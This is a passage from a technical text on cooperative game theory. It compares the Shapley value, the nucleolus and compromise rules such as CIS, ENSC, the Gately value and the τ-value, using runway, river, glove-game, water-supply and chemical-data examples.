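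The choice between local and upstream responsibility matters far more here than the choice between the two solutions. It changes region 1's charge under the Shapley value by 2⅔, while replacing the Shapley value with the nucleolus changes the charge by only 1/6. Li and colleagues propose a family of rules that includes both local and upstream sharing. In one simple compromise, each region would pay half the cost of its own segment, with the other half shared under the upstream game. The local payments form an additive game, so the two solutions would still agree under the same condition, but the gap between them would be half as large.

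### Grounds for choosing

Both rules have simple formulas in these games and both give divisions in the core, so neither computation nor basic stability settles the choice.

The best argument for the Shapley value here is that a player's charge does not depend on costs the player does not cause. Suppose airlines 1 and 2 each need a runway costing 2, while airline 3 needs one costing 10. The Shapley value and the nucleolus both charge airline 1 ⅔. If airline 2 then buys larger aircraft and needs a runway costing 6, airline 1's Shapley charge stays at ⅔, but its nucleolus charge rises to 1, although its own needs and the total cost are unchanged. The nucleolus charge rises because airlines 1 and 2 can no longer meet their needs by sharing a runway that costs 2. An adviser would find this hard to explain to airline 1. It would be even harder to explain to region 3 on a river why its nucleolus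 charge rises because of pollution in a segment upstream.

Oishi's 2019 paper uses a theorem by Chun and colleagues that makes this argument precise. The Shapley value is the only airport rule with these properties:

- Each airline pays between zero and its own cost.
- Each airline pays at least 1/n of its own cost.
- No airline pays more because another airline's cost rises.
- If the smallest airline pays and leaves, and the others subtract its payment from their costs, their charges stay the same.

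The nucleolus has all of these properties except the one about rising costs.

The nucleolus has an advantage when the largest airline pays first. Suppose airline 3 pays its Shapley charge of 6⅔ and leaves the negotiations. The others still have to raise 3⅓. Airline 1 needs a runway costing 2, and airline 2 cannot owe more than the remaining 3⅓. In this smaller problem, the Shapley value charges them 1 and 2⅓ instead of ⅔ and 2⅔, so airline 2 has a reason to reopen the agreement. If airline 3 instead pays its nucleolus charge of 6½, the others have to raise 3½, and the nucleolus again charges them 1 and 2½. This consistency is one of the properties that characterise the nucleolus in airport problems.

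For runways and rivers, the Shapley value seems the better choice unless the largest user is likely to settle separately. Everyone can check the bill segment by segment, and nobody pays for a runway segment they don't use or a river segment they couldn't have polluted.

A bidding ring has more reason to prefer the nucleolus. Oishi (2010) notes that most of the US Department of Justice's bid-rigging convictions result from whistle-blowers who were dissatisfied with their share. In the three-bidder ring, bidder 1 has the least to lose by exposing the others, and the nucleolus raises that bidder's gain from ⅔ to 1. This would make the ring harder to break, but it is not evidence that rings divide their gains this way. Rings have, however, used the nested knockouts that Graham and colleagues describe, which in many settings pay the Shapley value on average.

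## Equal-surplus and compromise rules

The nucleolus has a short formula for runways because their costs are nested. Several other rules have a short formula in every game, because they use only a few of the worths. They start from what each player earns alone, from what each player adds to everyone else, or from both. We call the second amount player i's final contribution:

Mᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

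For the three cities, these are 100, 120 and 130, so the cities cannot all receive theirs out of 220.

### Five rules and their formulas

- Equal division pays each player v(N)/n.
- The CIS value pays v(i) + (1/n)[v(N) − Σ v(j)], which is the player's stand-alone worth plus an equal share of the surplus.
- The ENSC value pays Mᵢ + (1/n)[v(N) − Σ Mⱼ], which is the player's final contribution minus an equal share of the shortfall.
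- The Gately value pays v(i) + t(Mᵢ − v(i)), where t = [v(N) − Σ v(j)]/Σ(Mⱼ − v(j)). Every player moves the same fraction t of the way from stand-alone worth to final contribution.
- The τ-value replaces v(i) in the Gately value with player i's minimal right mᵢ, and adjusts the fraction so that the payments still add up to v(N). The minimal right is the most that i could keep by forming a coalition and paying each partner that partner's final contribution.

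CIS stands for "centre of the imputation set". The imputation set is the set of efficient payoff vectors that give each player at least their stand-alone worth. ENSC stands for "egalitarian non-separable contribution".

| Rule | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division and CIS | 73.33 | 73.33 | 73.33 |
| Shapley value | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Gately value and τ-value | 62.86 | 75.43 | 81.71 |
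| ENSC and prenucleolus | 56.67 | 76.67 | 86.67 |

Equal division and CIS agree here only because no city saves anything alone. If two players are worth 10 and 0 alone and 12 together, equal division gives each of them 6, so the first player would do better alone. CIS, ENSC, the Shapley value and the prenucleolus all give them 11 and 1.

Dermot Gately proposed his rule in 1974 for sharing the gains from a joint investment in India's electricity grid. He compared what the other players would lose if player i left with what i would lose, a ratio he called the propensity to disrupt:

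(Mᵢ − xᵢ)/(xᵢ − v(i)).

At the Shapley value, this ratio is 0.54 for city 1, 0.60 for city 2 and 0.63 for city 3. The Gately value moves a little money from city 1 to the other two, which makes all three ratios 0.59.

Apart from the τ-value, these rules use at most the worths of single players, of the groups that leave out one player, and of the whole group. With 20 players, that is 41 numbers out of more than a million. Staudacher and Anwander (2019), in *Conditions for the uniqueness of the Gately point for cooperative games*, endorse an old criticism that the Gately value ignores the worths of all other groups. They also find superadditive games in which the value does not exist. In the three-player majority game, for example, each player's stand-alone worth and final contribution are both 0, so the only point between them gives every player 0, although the whole group's worth is 1.

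### One construction from two bounds

Gilles and van den Brink (2026), in *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games*, derive all five rules the same way. They choose a lower and an upper bound on each player's payoff, draw the line between the vector of lower bounds and the vector of upper bounds, and take the point on it whose payoffs sum to v(N).

| Rule | Lower bound for player i | Upper bound for player i |
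|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0 | v(N) |
| CIS | v(i) | v(N) minus the others' stand-alone worths |
| ENSC | Mᵢ − [Σ Mⱼ − v(N)]/(n − 1) | Mᵢ |
| Gately value | v(i) | Mᵢ |
| τ-value | mᵢ | Mᵢ |

The lower bounds must add up to at most v(N) and the upper bounds to at least v(N). The ENSC bounds in the table apply when the final contributions add up to at least v(N). For the cities, the lower bounds are 35, 55 and 65, and any two of them add up to what that pair of cities could save. If the final contributions add up to less than v(N), the final contributions become the lower bounds instead.

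Whether one of these rules shares the surplus equally depends on its bounds. For equal division, CIS and ENSC, a player's upper bound is what would remain if everyone else received only their lower bound. The distance between the bounds is then the same for every player, so each gets an equal share of the surplus. The Gately value and the τ-value use final contributions as the upper bound, and players with a larger distance between their bounds receive more of the surplus.

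Gilles and van den Brink also characterise these rules with two axioms. One requires that paying the lower bounds first and then dividing the rest gives the same result as dividing everything at once. The other requires payments proportional to the upper bounds whenever the lower bounds are zero. Equal division satisfies both axioms with suitable bounds, so being a compromise in this sense does not justify a rule. Any justification has to concern the bounds, and Gilles and van den Brink accept that the right choice depends on the application.

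The new KM-value uses each player's smallest and largest marginal contributions as bounds. It exists for every TU game, because in any order of arrival the players' contributions lie between these bounds and add up to v(N).

### Three players on one line

The Shapley value averages over coalitions of every size, and Dragan, Driessen and Funaki (1996), in *Collinearity between the Shapley value and the egalitarian division rules*, use a formula that separates the sizes. Let Aₕ be the average worth of all coalitions with h members, and Aₕ(i) the average worth of those that leave out player i. Then

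Shᵢ(v) = v(N)/n + Σ (1/h)[Aₕ − Aₕ(i)], for h from 1 to n − 1.

A player therefore receives more than an equal share if coalitions tend to be worth less without that player.

**Theorem.** In every three-player game, the Shapley value is the average of the CIS and ENSC values.

*Proof.* All three rules are covariant, so we can subtract the stand-alone worths. Only the difference at size 2 then remains in the formula, so the Shapley value pays v(N)/3 + ½[A₂ − A₂(i)]. CIS pays v(N)/3. ENSC pays v(N)/3 plus the amount by which Mᵢ exceeds the average final contribution, and that amount is A₂ − A₂(i). ∎

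For the cities, the average pair saves 103⅓ and the pair without city 1 saves 120, a difference of −16⅔. ENSC adds all of this difference to city 1's equal share of 73⅓, which gives 56⅔, while the Shapley value adds half of it, which gives 65. The prenucleolus equals ENSC in this game, which is why it differed from equal division by twice as much as the Shapley value did.

The Gately value lies on the same line. For any number of players, it is a fraction t of the way from CIS to ENSC, with t as defined above. In a three-player game it therefore agrees with the Shapley value if t = ½, or if CIS and ENSC are the same point. In the normalised game, where the pairs are worth a, b and c and the whole group is worth 1, t = 1/(3 − a − b − c). So, where the Gately value exists, it agrees with the Shapley value if and only if a + b + c = 1 or a = b = c. The prenucleolus agrees with the Shapley value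 under the same condition, even though the definition of the Gately value doesn't involve ranking excesses.

The Shapley value agrees with CIS or ENSC less often. It is the midpoint between them, so it equals either one only if the two are the same, which requires a = b = c.

### Glove games

The ends of the line can be far apart, as in the glove game. With the owner of the single left-hand glove listed first, the final contributions are 1, 0 and 0, which add up to the worth being divided.

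| Rule | Left glove | Right glove | Right glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| ENSC and nucleolus | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Gately value and the τ-value are also (1, 0, 0). The KM-value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because each owner's marginal contribution can be as low as 0 or as high as 1.

Driessen and Funaki (1991), in *Coincidence of and collinearity between game theoretic solutions*, proved that in every glove game the prenucleolus equals ENSC and the Shapley value lies between ENSC and CIS. The Shapley value must lie on the line through ENSC and CIS because a glove game has only two types of player, so once we know what each left-hand owner receives, efficiency and symmetry determine the rest.

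With one left-hand glove and r right-hand gloves, the left-hand owner completes a pair unless they arrive first, so their Shapley value is r/(r + 1). This is (r − 1)/r of the way from CIS to ENSC, a fraction that is 90 per cent with ten right-hand gloves and always below 1. The Shapley value and the prenucleolus agree exactly when there are as many left-hand gloves as right-hand gloves, in which case both give every owner ½. If one side has more gloves, the prenucleolus gives its owners nothing, but the Shapley value gives them something. *Type monotonic allocation schemes for multi–glove games*, by Brânzei, Solymosi and Tijs (2003), reports that the nucleolus also equals the τ-value in a more general class of glove markets.

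### Four or more players

Driessen and Funaki found that the Shapley value also lies on the line through CIS and ENSC in k-coalitional games, a family indexed by a coalition size k. It is a weighted combination of the two, but in some cases one weight is negative and the Shapley value lies outside the segment between them.

Dragan and colleagues found a wider condition under which the Shapley value lies on the line through CIS and ENSC. After we subtract the stand-alone worths, the differences Aₕ − Aₕ(i) at each size h must be a fixed multiple cₕ of the differences at size n − 1. Substituting these multiples into their formula places the Shapley value at the fraction Σ cₕ/h of the way from CIS to ENSC, where h runs from 2 to n − 1. With three players, this fraction is ½. With four players, the condition is also necessary when CIS and ENSC differ. It is not necessary with five players, since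 they give a five-player game that violates it and still has all three rules on one line.

Unanimity games show why the Shapley value usually doesn't lie on the line through CIS and ENSC. In the unanimity game on T, the Shapley value is 1/|T| of the way from CIS to ENSC, which is halfway for a pair and a third of the way for a trio. A game with dividends for both pairs and trios combines steps that cover different fractions of the way and point in different directions, so its Shapley value can lie off the line.

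Dragan and colleagues give a four-player example in which single players are worth 0. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} are also worth 0, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 1, and {1,4} and {2,4} are worth 2. The trio {1,2,3} is worth 1, the other trios are worth 2, and the whole group is worth 3.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| ENSC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
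| Shapley value | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 |

Players 1, 2 and 3 all have a final contribution of 1, so every point on the line gives them equal amounts. Only the Shapley value reflects that the pairs that include player 1 are worth 3 in total, while those that include player 3 are worth 2.

If all the dividends belong to coalitions of the same size k, the Gately value agrees with the Shapley value. A player's final contribution is then the sum of the dividends of the player's coalitions, and the Shapley value is that sum divided by k. The Gately value divides v(N) in proportion to final contributions, so the two are equal whenever v(N) is not zero. They agree in Deng and Papadimitriou's four-player game of triples, for example, but the prenucleolus differs from both, so for coalitions larger than pairs, agreement with the Gately value does not imply agreement with the prenucleolus.

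This result applies to power in organisations. *Game theoretic foundations of the Gately power measure for directed networks* (Gilles and Mallozzi, 2023) defines a group's worth as the number of subordinates whose superiors all belong to the group. Each subordinate therefore adds a unanimity game on their set of superiors. The Shapley value splits the worth from each subordinate equally among their superiors. The Gately value pools the worth from all subordinates who have more than one superior, and divides it in proportion to how many of these subordinates each superior has.

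Gilles and Mallozzi proved that the Shapley and Gately values agree if all shared subordinates have the same number of superiors. Suppose instead that managers 1 and 2 share one subordinate and managers 3, 4 and 5 share two. The Shapley value gives managers 1 and 2 ½ each, but the Gately value gives them 3/8 each. The Gately value is outside the core because managers 1 and 2 together receive only ¾, while their full control of one subordinate makes their coalition worth 1.

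The condition is not necessary. Gilles and Mallozzi offer an example to show this, but it does not work because every subordinate in it has two superiors. A working example has three managers and four subordinates. One subordinate reports to all three managers, and each of the other three reports to a different pair of managers. By symmetry, both measures give each manager 4/3.

### The midpoint in PS games

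We found earlier that in a PS game the Shapley value is halfway between a player's stand-alone worth and final contribution:

Shᵢ(v) = ½[v(i) + Mᵢ].

The four firms with joint projects illustrate this:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone worth | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| CIS | 11½ | 8½ | 13½ | 10½ | 44 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 44 |
| ENSC | 8½ | 7½ | 22½ | 5½ | 44 |
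| Final contribution | 17 | 16 | 31 | 14 | 78 |

**Theorem.** In a PS game, the Shapley value is the average of the CIS and ENSC values. It also equals the Gately value when the Gately value exists.

*Proof.* Adding the midpoint formula over all players gives Σ v(i) + Σ Mᵢ = 2v(N). The stand-alone worths therefore fall short of v(N) by the same amount as the final contributions exceed it. CIS adds an equal share of this amount to each stand-alone worth and ENSC subtracts the same share from each final contribution, so the shares cancel when we average the two. The midpoints add up to v(N) and lie on the line that defines the Gately value, so they are the Gately value. ∎

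Dhamal and colleagues used excesses to show that the Gately value equals the Shapley value in their clustering game. At the Shapley value, each player's excess equals that of the coalition of all other players, so the player and the others would lose equally if the player left. Every player's propensity to disrupt is therefore 1. The same argument applies to every PS game. The KM-value also equals the Shapley value in these games, because the Shapley value is halfway between each player's smallest and largest marginal contributions.

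Outside the class of PS games, the average of CIS and ENSC gives each player their midpoint plus an equal share of whatever the midpoints leave over. The cities' midpoints are 50, 60 and 65, leaving 45 of the 220 to divide. Adding 15 to each midpoint gives the Shapley value, which the average always equals in three-player games.

In terms of dividends, the midpoint exceeds player i's Shapley value by

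Σ (½ − 1/|T|)·d(T), over the coalitions T with at least three members that contain i.

With three or four players, this sum is zero for every player only in PS games. With five players, setting the sum to zero for every player gives five equations, while the PS property gives eleven, so the Shapley value is also the midpoint in some games that are not PS games.

The τ-value needs a further condition, because a minimal right can exceed the player's stand-alone worth. In convex games it never does, so the τ-value equals the Gately value, and both agree with the Shapley value if the game is also a PS game. Convexity isn't necessary for this agreement. The firms' game is not convex, because firms 2 and 4 compete with each other, but no firm could keep more than its stand-alone worth after paying its partners their final contributions, so the τ-value is also (10, 8, 18, 8).

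Kar and colleagues' three-player example shows how the τ-value can differ from the Shapley value. The players' final contributions are 2, 3 and 1. Player 2 is worth 0 alone, but could join player 1 to earn 3, give player 1 its final contribution of 2 and keep 1. This raises player 2's minimal right to 1, while the minimal rights of players 1 and 3 equal their stand-alone worths of 1. The τ-value is therefore (1⅓, 1⅔, 1), while the Shapley value is (1½, 1½, 1). In a PS game where the τ-value exists, it agrees with the Shapley value exactly when the vector of minimal rights lies on the line between the stand-alone worths and the final contributions.

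### 1-convex games

In the games that Theo Driessen introduced in 1985 as 1-convex, the nucleolus is easy to compute but usually differs from the Shapley value. The definition uses a coalition's gap, which is the sum of its members' final contributions minus its worth:

g(S) = Σ Mᵢ − v(S), over the players i in S.

A game is 1-convex if g(N) is at least 0 and no non-empty coalition has a gap smaller than g(N). Any non-empty coalition could then give every outsider their final contribution out of v(N) and still have at least its own worth left. Every efficient division that gives no player more than their final contribution is therefore in the core.

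*1-Convex Transferable Utility Games* (Dehez) describes the resulting core as a regular simplex, a triangle for three players. At each corner, one player bears the whole gap g(N) and the others receive their full final contributions. The nucleolus is the centre, where the players share the gap equally, so it equals ENSC. It also equals the τ-value.

In one of Dehez's examples, the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 6, 4 and 8, the whole group is worth 10 and single players are worth 0. The players' final contributions are 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 12, or 2 more than the group's worth. The nucleolus subtracts ⅔ from each and gives (1⅓, 5⅓, 3⅓). The Shapley value is (2⅓, 4⅓, 3⅓), which is outside the core because it gives player 1 more than its final contribution of 2.

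The nucleolus and the Shapley value agree on a 1-convex game if it is also convex. The gap is then the same for every non-empty coalition, and subtracting the stand-alone worths leaves a coalition of s players with (s − 1)g(N). This is a clique game whose only clique contains every player. Some bankruptcy games have this form. Suppose an estate of 1,000 faces claims of 150, 200, 350 and 400, and a coalition is worth what remains after the other creditors receive their claims in full. The claims exceed the estate by 100, and no three of them add up to more than 1,000, so under both rules each creditor loses 25 and the payments are 125, 175, 325 and 375.

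Voting games with exactly one veto player are also 1-convex, but some of them, such as the glove game, are not convex. Dehez says that all of them are convex, which would make the two rules agree on every such game.

One of Dehez's applications comes from European rules that require chemical firms to submit data on their products. Suppose three firms each need three studies, worth 6, 9 and 12. Firm 1 has none of them, firm 2 has the first two and firm 3 has the last two. Under the nucleolus, firm 1 pays 6 to firm 3 and firm 2 receives nothing. Under the Shapley value, firm 1 pays 9, of which 1½ goes to firm 2 and 7½ to firm 3. Under the nucleolus, firm 1 pays nothing for the study that two firms own, as with informants who know about the same market. If each study had exactly one owner, the rules would agree.

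The prenucleolus can also equal ENSC in games that are not 1-convex. Driessen and Funaki prove that the two are equal whenever the groups that leave out just one player have the largest excess at ENSC. These groups' excesses add up to the same total under every division, and ENSC makes them equal, so no other division can lower the largest one. The cities' game meets this condition but is not 1-convex.

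Driessen and Funaki apply the condition to Suzuki and Nakayama's 1976 model of water supply in Kanagawa prefecture, Japan. Two farmers' associations, on the Sakawa and Sagami rivers, have water to spare, and three cities need more. By cooperating, they save 679.2 (in units of 100 million yen). The Shapley and Gately values in the table follow from the same savings data.

| | Sakawa farmers | Sagami farmers | Kanagawa | Yokohama | Kawasaki |
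|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final contribution | 116.4 | 116.7 | 122.7 | 243.5 | 307.3 |
| CIS | 135.8 | 135.8 | 135.8 | 135.8 | 135.8 |
| Gately value | 87.2 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 182.4 | 230.2 |
| ENSC and nucleolus | 70.9 | 71.2 | 77.2 | 198.0 | 261.8 |
| Shapley value | 71.7 | 100.9 | 94.6 | 193.3 | 218.7 |

The two associations add almost the same amount to the full group, so ENSC and the Gately value treat them almost alike. But the Sagami farmers could save 201 with Yokohama alone or 238 with Kawasaki alone, while the Sakawa farmers could save only 47 or 56. The Shapley value gives the Sagami farmers 29 more because of these savings. Whether they deserve it depends on whether they could really make those smaller agreements. If all five parties are certain to sign, what each association adds to the full group describes its position well enough.

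### One axiom between equal division and the Shapley value

René van den Brink showed in 2007 that changing one axiom turns a characterization of the Shapley value into one of equal division, which ignores what each player contributes. *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) restates the result. The changed axiom applies to nullifying players instead of null players. A nullifying player reduces the worth of every coalition it joins to zero. For example, a firm under sanctions would be a nullifying player if its presence disqualified any consortium from a contract.

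If we keep efficiency, symmetry and linearity but give the zero payment to nullifying players, the only rule left is equal division.

The proof resembles Shapley's but replaces unanimity games with simpler ones. For each coalition T, there is a game in which T is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. If T is smaller than N, every player outside T is nullifying and receives 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they receive equal payments, which must also be 0 because N is worth 0. If T is N, symmetry gives each player 1/n. Every game is a sum of these simple games, each multiplied by its coalition's worth, so linearity gives each player v(N)/n.

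Two three-player games show how the Shapley value and equal division differ. In the unanimity game on {1,2}, player 3 is null. The Shapley value gives player 3 nothing, while equal division gives player 3 1/3. If instead {1,2} is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0, player 3 is nullifying. Equal division then gives everyone nothing, while the Shapley value gives player 3 −1/3 and the others 1/6 each.

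The null player axiom is easier to defend as a principle of reward than the nullifying player axiom, because it applies in games where there is something to divide. A game with a nullifying player always has v(N) = 0, so the nullifying player axiom affects how a nonzero worth is divided only when combined with linearity. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues share Feys's ethical doubts about the null player axiom and apply them to the division of national income. Those doubts are a good reason not to divide national income by the Shapley value, but a weaker reason not to use it when three cities share the savings from a power line.

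Equal division and the Shapley value share most of their axioms but do not often agree. They agree only when every player has the same Shapley value, which imposes n − 1 equations on the worths. With two players, this means that both must be worth the same alone. Among the unanimity games, the two rules agree only on the one for the whole group. The prenucleolus agrees with the Shapley value on all unanimity games, although it is not linear.

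Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues also weaken the null player axiom. If we add to a game another game in which player i is null, they let i's payment change, but only by an amount that depends on what the whole group earns in the added game. With efficiency, linearity and symmetry, this allows every rule of the form

α·(equal division) + (1 − α)·(Shapley value),

where α can be any number. A rule with α = 0.01 pays almost the same as the Shapley value in every game, but it agrees exactly only where equal division does.
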